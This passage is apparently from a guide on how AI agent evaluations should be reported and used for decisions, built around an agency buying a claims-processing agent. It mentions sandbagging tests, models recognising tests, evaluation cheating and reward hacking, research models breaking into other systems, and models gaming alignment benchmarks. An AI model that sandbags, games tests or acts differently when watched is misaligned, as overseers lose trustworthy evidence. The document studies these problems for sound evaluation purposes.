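Leaving out results can change a score more than any of these settings can. McCaslin and colleagues cite research showing that some companies tested several variants of a model to do well on a particular benchmark. Suppose a vendor has ten versions of an agent, each with a 72% chance of passing any claim. On a test of 50 claims, the best of the ten would score more than 80% on average. A vendor that published only that score would exaggerate the agent's ability without falsifying anything. Disqualifying runs can also change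 a score. OpenAI recommends reporting which successes reviewers rejected, why, and how much the result depends on those rejections. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating.

Transcripts contain information that a score cannot convey. Princeton University researchers learned from τ-bench transcripts that the most common violation, across all the models they tested, was charging or refunding the wrong amount. A benefits agency would want to know that. Transcripts can also give readers reason to doubt a reassuring score. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it understood that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test, compared with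 none in a version without that threat. OpenAI considers this reporting useful because readers learn both facts.

An evaluation report should name its funders, which takes only a sentence. An evaluation funded by a vendor may be sound, but readers have good reason to look harder at the choice of tasks and the excluded results. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) ends with a list of its sponsors, including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn.

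### How the main standards compare

AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark tests, is the US draft that other standards most often build on. NIST announced it in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until March 31. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version.

| Standard | Binding? | Covers agents? | Items on the list that it covers |
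|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter, Appendix 3 | Voluntary, but supports binding duties under the EU AI Act | Yes: tool use and autonomy are among the capabilities that developers should consider | General requirements: internal validity, external validity and reproducibility |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft, January 2026) | No | Yes, in automated benchmark tests | Purpose, settings, uncertainty, results for each task and careful wording of claims; repeat runs and transcripts are less firmly required |
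| McCaslin and colleagues, STREAM (2025) | No | Not specifically: it covers chemical and biological benchmarks | Nearly all, but little on budgets, excluded results and transcripts, and nothing on funding |
| RAND (May 2025) | No | Not specifically: it covers benchmarks and studies of AI's effect on people | Suggestions for each stage from design to documentation, with the same three aims as the EU code |
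| NAAIMES (July 2026) | No | No, though many of its practices apply to them | Nearly all, but evaluators need only keep transcripts, not publish them; nothing on funding |
| OpenAI (May 2026) | No | Yes, they are its main subject | Claim, tasks, system, budget, elicitation and validity checks; no intervals, human baselines or funding |
| Reuel and colleagues, Evaluation Cards (June 2026) | No | Yes, with extra fields for them | Most, including whether the developer or an outsider reported the result |

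Only the EU code has legal weight, and only indirectly. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to evaluate models that pose systemic risk and test them against attacks, and following the code is a voluntary way to show compliance. According to NAAIMES, Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result reflects what the evaluator intended to test rather than a fault in the setup. Reproducibility means that someone else could repeat the evaluation and get a similar result.

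These aims are sensible, but two companies could pursue them with very different reports. RAND published its suggestions partly to help developers meet the same three aims. Neither document entitles the benefits agency to any information, because the EU duties fall on developers of the most powerful models, and the agency may be buying from a company that builds its product on someone else's model. The agency can get the same information by making the list a condition of the tender.

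For a buyer of agents, OpenAI's list and STREAM complement each other. OpenAI's list covers the harness and the budget in detail, because these affect agents more than chatbots. But an evaluator could follow the whole list and still publish "72% against 64%" with no interval. STREAM asks for uncertainty measures, the number of runs, human baselines and the agreement between graders. If there is no human baseline, it asks developers to explain why and give another comparison. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for chemistry and biology with advice from 23 experts, but expect that extending it to areas such as cybersecurity would be fairly easy.

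OpenAI also has an interest here, because its playbook is guidance for outside evaluators on testing models like its own. Much of the advice, such as using the strongest credible harness, prevents scores that are too low. This helps regulators looking for dangerous capabilities, but it also helps a company that wants its products to compare well. However, the playbook also requires checks for reward hacking and contamination, which tend to lower scores.

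The standards agree on a good deal, but they were not developed independently. NAAIMES based its document on existing guidance, especially the NIST draft. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the NAAIMES document as the network's first guidance of this kind. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), then took both documents as a starting point and set out principles for evaluations of any kind, not only automated ones. Agreement among these bodies helps anyone who wants comparable reports, but it is weak evidence that the shared advice is complete. For instance, none of the detailed lists from McCaslin and colleagues, NAAIMES and OpenAI includes funding.

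*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a NIST draft, describes a four-stage method that organizations can use to design tests around their own goals, and it covers agents. It may suit the benefits agency better than a guide to public benchmarks, although it is mainly about how to test rather than what to publish. The comment period on the draft closed in October.

### Should repeat runs be optional?

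The NIST draft lists the number of attempts at each task as one of the settings evaluators choose. Princeton University researchers say the draft treats that choice mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They argue that repeat runs should be "a fundamental protocol requirement rather than an optional parameter", because a single run can't show whether an agent always fails the same tasks. They want reports to include how much each task's results vary between runs and how the score changes when the instructions are reworded.

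Whether they are right depends on what the evaluator concludes about the agent. New tasks do more than repeats to make an estimate of its pass rate precise, so always requiring repeats would make some evaluators spend money that would be better spent on new tasks. But anyone who calls an agent dependable, or proposes to let it work unsupervised, should have to repeat the test. The agency could also repeat only part of the test. Running ten of the 50 claims another four times each would add 40 runs per agent and would probably show whether inconsistency is a serious problem.

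The NIST draft describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Researchers at Princeton University support this, but want NIST to treat transcripts as a prerequisite for judging an agent's safety, not only as a way to make results reproducible. Their position seems right for an agent that makes payments, because the agent may skip an identity check and still produce the correct final result.

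Most of this guidance concerns tests in which the AI works alone. Human uplift studies measure how access to AI affects people's performance, usually in a randomized trial. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that such studies increasingly inform decisions about releasing and governing advanced AI. METR's trials with programmers used a similar method. NAAIMES leaves uplift studies out of its guidance, and STREAM covers them only with preliminary advice in an appendix. On November 24, 2026, NIST, a US government agency, published draft guidance on these studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and invited comments until February 22. "SI" is short for "super intelligence", the US administration's current term for AI. A report on an uplift study needs details that a benchmark report doesn't, such as how the evaluators recruited people, what the group without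 AI could use instead, and who dropped out.

### How often reports give these details

Published results usually include very little of this information. Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 results, covering 635 benchmarks and 5,816 models, from public leaderboards, evaluation software and other researchers. They checked how many of the details in their standard were reported with each result.

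They started with the minimum that someone would need to repeat a test. For an ordinary benchmark, this means the temperature setting and the maximum length of the model's output. For an agent benchmark, it also includes the harness, the evaluation plan and the evaluation limits. They looked at 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric:

- 96.5% lacked at least one of these details.
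- 95.6% lacked the maximum output length, and 93.9% lacked the temperature.
- On agent benchmarks, every combination lacked the plan and the limits.

The collection has results from both the developer and an independent evaluator for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. For these pairs, the independent evaluators supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic details needed to repeat the test, and the developers supplied none.

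The benchmarks themselves also had little documentation. The standard has 28 fields, such as the benchmark's goals, scoring rules, intended uses and known limitations. The median benchmark had three of them (10.7%).

These figures probably make reporting look somewhat worse than it is. Reuel and colleagues take benchmark descriptions from a separate set of automatically generated summaries, which covers only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark therefore probably has no summary, and it would score badly even if its designers had published a thorough paper. It is also suspicious that limits are missing in exactly 100% of cases, because at least some evaluators report them. Li and colleagues, for example, published the 45-minute limit for ORAgentBench. More likely, the leaderboards and data files in this collection have no place to record limits. The gap between developers and outsiders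 could partly have the same cause, if outsiders more often use software that saves the settings automatically.

Reuel and colleagues reply that anyone using the same public sources would find the same gaps. That is a fair point for buyers who see only a leaderboard ranking, because a detail on page 40 of a technical paper doesn't help them. But gaps in these sources don't show that evaluators never published the details.

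The study also shows that results are rarely checked, since 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. Most of these single reports came from outsiders, such as the organizations that run leaderboards. Developers were the only source more often for agent benchmarks (15.1%) than for safety benchmarks (0.8%), so independent checks are scarcer for the products the agency is buying.

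Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%). Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold ignores random variation, so chance may explain some of these differences. Suppose two honest evaluators each run Agent A once on the agency's 50 claims, and half of the variance in its results comes from random variation between runs on the same claim. Their scores would then differ by more than 5 points about 43% of the time. A reader can't tell whether a difference comes from chance or from the setup unless both evaluators report intervals and settings.

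A smaller study also found gaps. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) designed a short standard form in *EvalCards*, a separate project despite the similar name, and filled it in for three models. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, they listed 11 capability benchmarks but gave no metric for 6 of them, and they had no safety evaluation or outside risk assessment to enter. The three models are not agents and are too few to generalize from, but Zhu and colleagues' audit found reporting gaps in agent benchmarks too.

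McCaslin and colleagues describe the same problem in developers' reports on dangerous capabilities, which often omit basic details of the method. Outsiders can also use their checklist as a rubric to grade such reports. Reuel and colleagues show readers what is missing and let them judge it, deliberately giving no grades or pass marks. This may win more cooperation from developers, but it also puts less pressure on them.

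### What disclosure costs

Evaluators have some good reasons to withhold details. If the agency publishes its 50 claims with the correct decisions, vendors can train on them, and the agency will need a new test for its next purchase. OpenAI recommends private or newly written tasks where possible. In July 2026, NIST started a program to grade models in selected areas on data their developers haven't seen (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*; PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*).

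Outsiders can't check a private test for mistakes, so it could contain as many broken tasks as SWE-Bench Pro without their knowing. The agency could publish the specification for its claims and a few example tasks that it won't use again, then let an independent auditor inspect the rest. It can publish everything once it retires the test.

Some details are too dangerous to publish. A full report on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, for example, might include instructions for making one. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave such details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. Because the public then has to trust the third party, the statement should say what the party saw, what it could not see, and whether it agrees with the developer's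 conclusion, rather than only confirm that a review took place.

Trade secrets are harder because a vendor can apply the term to almost anything. OpenAI's list of what to report applies "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". An agent's instructions and the design of its harness may well be valuable to competitors, but a vendor can state how many tasks there were, how many attempts the agent had, which results it left out and who paid without revealing any secrets. If it withholds those details as confidential, the agency should treat the score as an advertisement. The vendor can show the instructions to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

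Claimants' privacy is another reason to restrict access to transcripts. The agency can publish transcripts about fictional claimants, but those from a trial on live claims contain people's incomes, addresses and medical details. In a small town, removing names may not be enough to prevent people from being identified. The agency can give auditors the full transcripts and publish only totals and a few examples rewritten with invented people.

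Most items take little effort to disclose, because the evaluator already knows the number of tasks, the version of the agent and the source of the money. A human baseline takes much more work. If ten officers each process 50 claims at 40 minutes a claim, the baseline takes about 333 hours of staff time. Repeat runs and expert grading are also expensive. NAAIMES does not specify which practices an evaluator with little money should put first, but there is no good reason to omit the items that take little effort.

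Writing the report also takes time, and developers often do it on tight commercial schedules. McCaslin and colleagues therefore offer a three-page template. Reuel and colleagues doubt that more forms will help, because evaluators have rarely adopted earlier ones, and filling in each one by hand repeats work already done for other documents. Their software collects the details automatically from existing sources, but it can't find unpublished details, so a buyer who needs those still has to ask for them.

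Readers need different amounts of detail. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff, and the policy staff said they needed clear conclusions because they had little time to piece together technical details. The Evaluation Cards website therefore presents the same record to researchers as a list of missing settings and to regulators as sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The agency could similarly publish a one-page summary, put the settings and results for each claim in an annex, and give its auditor access to everything. Dhar and colleagues would add a way to challenge the report, with a named team to reply, a timetable, and corrections when a complaint is justified.

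A fully disclosed evaluation can still be a bad one. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, which McCaslin and colleagues distinguish from the quality of the evaluation. They also cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests on its diesel cars. A detailed report on those tests would have been just as misleading if the company had left out the manipulation. An evaluation report therefore needs outside auditors who can compare it with the transcripts and rerun some of the tasks.

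### The agency's result as a short report

The agency's headline was that Agent A beat Agent B by 72% to 64%. A report that meets the list, with the missing details invented, might read as follows:

> The agency tested whether Agent A or Agent B correctly processes more housing claims of the kinds in its test. It decided beforehand to call one agent better only if the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. Agent A passed 36 of 50 claims (72%, interval 58% to 82%) and Agent B passed 32 (64%, interval 50% to 76%). The difference is 8 points (interval −4 to +20), so the test does not establish which agent is better. These intervals describe uncertainty about performance on similar claims. Officers wrote the claims from memory, using fictional claimants. Agent A passed 32 of the 40 complete files and 4 of the 10 with missing or contradictory documents, and Agent B passed 25 and 7. About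 half of the agency's real files are incomplete or contradictory. The agency tested version 4.2 of Agent A and version 2.0 of Agent B from March 2 to 6, alternating between them. Both ran on their vendors' servers with standard tools, settings and safeguards, and had one attempt of up to 30 minutes at each claim. The average cost per claim was $1.10 for Agent A and $0.70 for Agent B. The vendors showed the agents' instructions and the names of the underlying models only to the agency's auditor. A program compared the payment, the letter and the recorded reasons with an answer key. Two officers read all 100 transcripts without seeing the program's verdicts and reached the same ones. An agent that did nothing passed no claims. Ten randomly chosen officers processed the same claims and scored between 68% and 94%, with an average of 82%. Agent B's server failed during two claims, and it passed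 one of them when the agency ran them again. Counting both as failures would reduce its total to 31. The agency left out no other results. The test does not show whether either agent would decide the same claim the same way twice, or whether it treats different groups of claimants equally. The agency has published the transcripts for five claims, which it will not use again, and its auditor can read the rest. The agency paid for the test. The vendors provided free access to their agents and did not see the claims beforehand.

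The report discloses everything on the list, although the test it describes is still weak. It includes details missing from the headline, so either vendor could object that officers wrote the claims from memory, and Agent B's vendor could ask the agency to reweight the scores to match its real intake.

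## Making a decision on uncertain evidence

Suppose the agency had decided before the test to buy only an agent that handles at least 70% of claims correctly. Agent A scored 72%, but its interval runs from 58% to 82%, so its true rate could be above or below 70%. Even if the 50 claims are a fair sample, the agency has to test more, run a limited pilot, or decide now based on which mistake would be worse.

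### When the interval includes the threshold

How much a wrong decision matters depends on the reason for the threshold. Suppose an officer needs 40 minutes to process a claim by hand and 28 minutes to check the agent's work, and redoes every claim the agent gets wrong. The agent then saves time only if its success rate is above 28/40, or 70%. At 82% it would save about 5 minutes per claim, and at 58% it would waste about 5 minutes. A wrong decision here would only waste a few minutes per claim, but if the threshold is there to limit wrongful refusals that officers fail to notice, a wrong decision could leave people unable to pay their rent.

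More testing may not settle the question in a reasonable amount of time. If Agent A kept scoring 72%, the agency would need about 1,900 claims before the lower end of the interval reached 70%, and officers would spend roughly 1,300 hours working out the correct decisions. If the agent's true rate were 80%, about 150 claims would give an 80% chance of the lower end reaching 70%. An agent therefore needs more testing the closer it is to the threshold, although a wrong decision usually does less harm there.

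The agency could instead keep the 50-claim test and require the lower end of the interval to be above 70%. An agent would then have to pass at least 42 of the 50 claims. But an agent with a true rate of 80% would do that only 31% of the time, so the rule would reject most such agents.

A pilot gathers more evidence while the agent does useful work. If officers review its decisions on 400 live claims from the agency's real intake before any takes effect, the margin of error falls to about 4 points. The agency should fix the length of the pilot beforehand. If it calculates the interval at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as an interval excludes 70%, it will wrongly exclude a true rate of exactly 70% about 14% of the time, instead of 5%.

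If the agency has to decide now, it can compare the expected costs. The simple Bayesian calculation described earlier gives Agent A about a 59% chance of having a true rate above 70%. Suppose that buying an inadequate agent costs three times as much as turning down an adequate one. The expected cost of buying is 0.41 × 3 = 1.23, compared with 0.59 × 1 = 0.59 for turning it down, so the agency shouldn't buy. If both mistakes cost the same, it should. In general, with q as the probability that the agent is adequate, buying is the better choice when:

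q > (cost of buying an inadequate agent) / (sum of the two costs)

With a ratio of three to one, the agency needs to be at least 75% sure.

### Which end of the interval to use

The lower end of the interval matters most to a buyer who wants evidence that an agent is good enough, while a regulator who wants evidence that a model is not too dangerous should look at the upper end.

Suppose a regulator will restrict any model that succeeds in more than 10% of attempts at a certain cyberattack. A model succeeds in 2 of 50 attempts, or 4%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 13%, so the regulator can't conclude that the true rate is below the limit. The regulator should leave a further margin for weak elicitation, since the interval doesn't account for the chance that someone else could get a higher success rate from the model.

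These rules also give companies a reason to test thoroughly. A larger test narrows the interval, so a vendor with a good agent can raise the lower end and a developer with a safe model can reduce the upper end. If the regulator acted only when the lower end was above 10%, a developer would benefit from small tests, because a wide interval would nearly always include rates under the limit.

### What zero failures proves

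For severe harms, the number of failures in a test is often zero. Suppose an agent has a probability p of making a certain serious error on any claim. The chance that it makes none in n independent runs is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest error rate that a clean test leaves plausible at the 95% level, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

For 50 runs, p is 5.8%, so an agent with no failures in those runs could still have a failure rate that high. (The Wilson interval for a perfect score had a limit of 7% because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% at each end.) Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a good approximation of p.

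| Independent runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this would allow in 100,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 5,800 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Suppose the error is stopping rent payments to someone entitled to them. At a rate of 0.1%, an agency with 100,000 claims a year would do this to about 100 households. A 50-claim test would show no errors 95% of the time, so an error-free result barely distinguishes this agent from one that never makes the error. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free runs. If one failure occurs, the agency needs about 4,700 runs in total, with no other failures, to support the same claim.

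Targeted tests can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose officers suspect that the agent confuses claimants who share a name and date of birth, and that 2% of claims carry this risk. If the agent handles 300 such claims without an error, its failure rate on them is probably below 1%, so this cause adds less than 0.02 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Showing this with randomly chosen claims would take about 15,000 runs. But targeted tests only cover risks somebody has thought of.

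A second safeguard, such as review by officers, also helps. Suppose the agent handles 300 random claims without wrongly stopping a payment, and officers catch all 29 errors that the agency planted in other files. This suggests that the agent wrongly stops payment on at most about 1% of claims and officers miss at most about 10% of errors, so at most about 0.1% of claims would end in a wrongly stopped payment. However, a claim confusing enough to mislead the agent may also mislead the officer, and then the two rates can't simply be multiplied.

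The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the agency runs the same 50 claims 60 times each, it has 3,000 runs but only 50 different claims. An agent that always treats the same claim in the same way would give no new information after the first round, and the limit would stay at almost 6%. Failures in use can also have a common cause. A faulty software update may affect thousands of claims in one afternoon, and an applicant who finds a trick may tell others.

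Another common cause is that the model recognizes it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model able to tell tests from real use could look harmless in an evaluation and behave differently afterwards. Thousands of clean runs would then show only how the model behaves when it recognizes a test. For harms so severe that a single occurrence is unacceptable, evaluators can't run enough tests to rule them out anyway, so the decision has to rest largely on limits to what the agent can do.

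### Outside auditors and the bills in Congress

The agency can inspect its own test, but outsiders have to trust much of what AI developers report about dangerous capabilities. After OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had broken into other organizations' systems, Holz pointed out in *Who checks what AI can do?* that nobody outside those companies could have discovered or verified what happened. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select.

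Under the White House's voluntary AI accord of September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have promised to set up internal safety teams and engage outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. These controls should, among other things, keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the January date. The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

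Hiring an auditor doesn't guarantee useful findings. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) considers how to make outside evaluators' access produce useful results. An auditor who works on site but sees only the files the company selects may learn less than one who works remotely and chooses which transcripts to read. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited model access, information and time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

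More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organizations signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which makes more specific demands. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on the findings. They also want each company to give access to several evaluation organizations and let them publish their disagreements. This matters because a second auditor with the same access can show how much a conclusion depends on the first auditor's judgment.

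In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Both arrangements are voluntary, so neither gives the public a right to the results.

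Illinois has gone further with a law, described in *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), that will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, starting in 2028. Such an audit checks whether a company follows the rules, which is a narrower question than whether its models are safe.

Congress is considering three proposals that would give evaluations direct legal consequences. As Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None is law. They differ in what they would add:

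- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

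The difference between requiring approval for a model and only letting the government block it matters most when a test is inconclusive. A developer that needs approval probably can't release the model until it supplies better evidence, but if the government can only block, the model probably goes on sale unless officials find enough evidence to stop it. Limits on how quickly capabilities grow would be even harder to apply, because somebody would have to measure how fast a company's models are improving.

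### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the acceleration of AI R&D at Anthropic from August to October 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR saw data on computing power and scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it did not test the unreleased models itself.

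The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it.

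METR attributes most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI helping with the research, but stresses that this is a judgment. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave these answers little weight, since someone can set up experiments much faster and still wait just as long for the results. METR's earlier trials with programmers also showed that people can misjudge how much time AI saves them.

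Readers can't check much of the rest, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and METR says it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, but METR says the redactions leave readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

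That judgment deserves some weight because METR controlled its own conclusions, took no payment and could say which findings depended on redacted evidence. It has also been willing to criticize Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because of a small and poorly framed staff survey.

Bot Mutiny also gives several reasons for caution. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

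How much the missing evidence matters depends on the decision. A government deciding whether to prepare for faster AI progress doesn't need to see it, because the public analysis can't rule out a near-tripling of the earlier pace. But it should ask for the full evidence before halting a company's training, because a halt would impose a large cost. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress subpoena the evidence. Officials could then inspect the details without giving them to Anthropic's competitors.

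The same work also produced a result close to a threshold. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that the private version called it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded 2, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An early warning should depend on the upper end of the range, since it's meant to come before anyone is sure. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models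 and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

### How much rigor to demand

Some critics think weak evaluations are worse than none because they make dangerous systems look safe. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* argues that a flagship project of people worried about AI risk ended up helping the companies that worried them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) supports outside assessment in principle but warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

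Cotra (2026), who works in the field, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether advanced AI might try to escape human control, and that a model with good scores on alignment benchmarks may only have learned to game them. Cotra therefore worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. An accountant can check a company's books because there are rules for keeping them, but AI developers have no comparable rules for making claims about risk. This argument is stronger against certifying AI as safe than against collecting evidence, and Cotra wants evidence about risk to be public so that standards can develop.

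Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, accepts most criticisms of evaluations and describes contaminated tests, unclear scores and unfair comparisons with people. But he thinks ignoring evaluations is also a mistake, because policymakers would then decide without evidence, and they can learn something even from a bad evaluation if they understand what it measured. Even a rigorous evaluation has no value if its result can't change anyone's decision. He thinks a useful evaluation needs information about exactly what the evaluators did, context for interpreting the result, and a clear framework for acting on it.

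Wei (2025), a fellow at the research organization RAND, gives similar advice in *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations* to people who design tests for governments. Wei recommends testing capabilities that policymakers care about and can act on, even if others are more worrying in isolation. The evaluator then has to balance realism against cost. Multiple-choice questions are the cheapest method, followed by open-ended questions, long tasks and human uplift studies. Finally, the evaluator should connect the result to a specific way harm could happen, a risk threshold and a possible response. Wei also warns against comparing each model only with the one before it, because small increases in danger can add up to a large one.

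If evaluators follow Wei's advice and test only what officials already worry about, they may miss new dangers. For example, the six benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues examined had no questions about evading human oversight, so somebody has to test such capabilities before there is a policy for them. Still, the advice would help the benefits agency avoid spending months on a study that couldn't affect its purchase.

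The other argument against very high standards is that they take time to meet. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, and Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.1 in October and Fable 5.2 in November. A year-long study, even an excellent one, might describe a product that is no longer sold. A regulator that waits for conclusive evidence about each model will in effect allow every model.

The two sides disagree less if the standard of evidence depends on how the result will be used. If a model breaks into a realistic network in a crude test, that is useful evidence of danger, but a regulator can learn very little from a failure on the same test. Weak evidence can therefore justify a warning, a closer look or a temporary limit, but it shouldn't justify removing a safeguard. Acting on weak evidence also leads to false alarms that delay useful products, so temporary limits should have an end date and the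 developer should know what evidence would lift them.

If the agency keeps evaluating the agent, it has less need to get everything right before its first decision. Ho and colleagues argue that existing law on performance measurement, evidence-based policymaking and procurement already gives public bodies the mandate and authority to do this. The agency could start with officers approving every decision, then relax the checks for types of claims on which the agent has a long record of success. Its contract should require the vendor to announce every change to the model or harness, since clean runs on an old version are only indirect evidence about a new one. Rerunning the original 50 claims after each update would be an easy first check, but it would reliably detect only a drop of about 17 points or more. To find smaller changes, officers would have to keep reviewing a random sample of live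 decisions for as long as the agency uses the agent.
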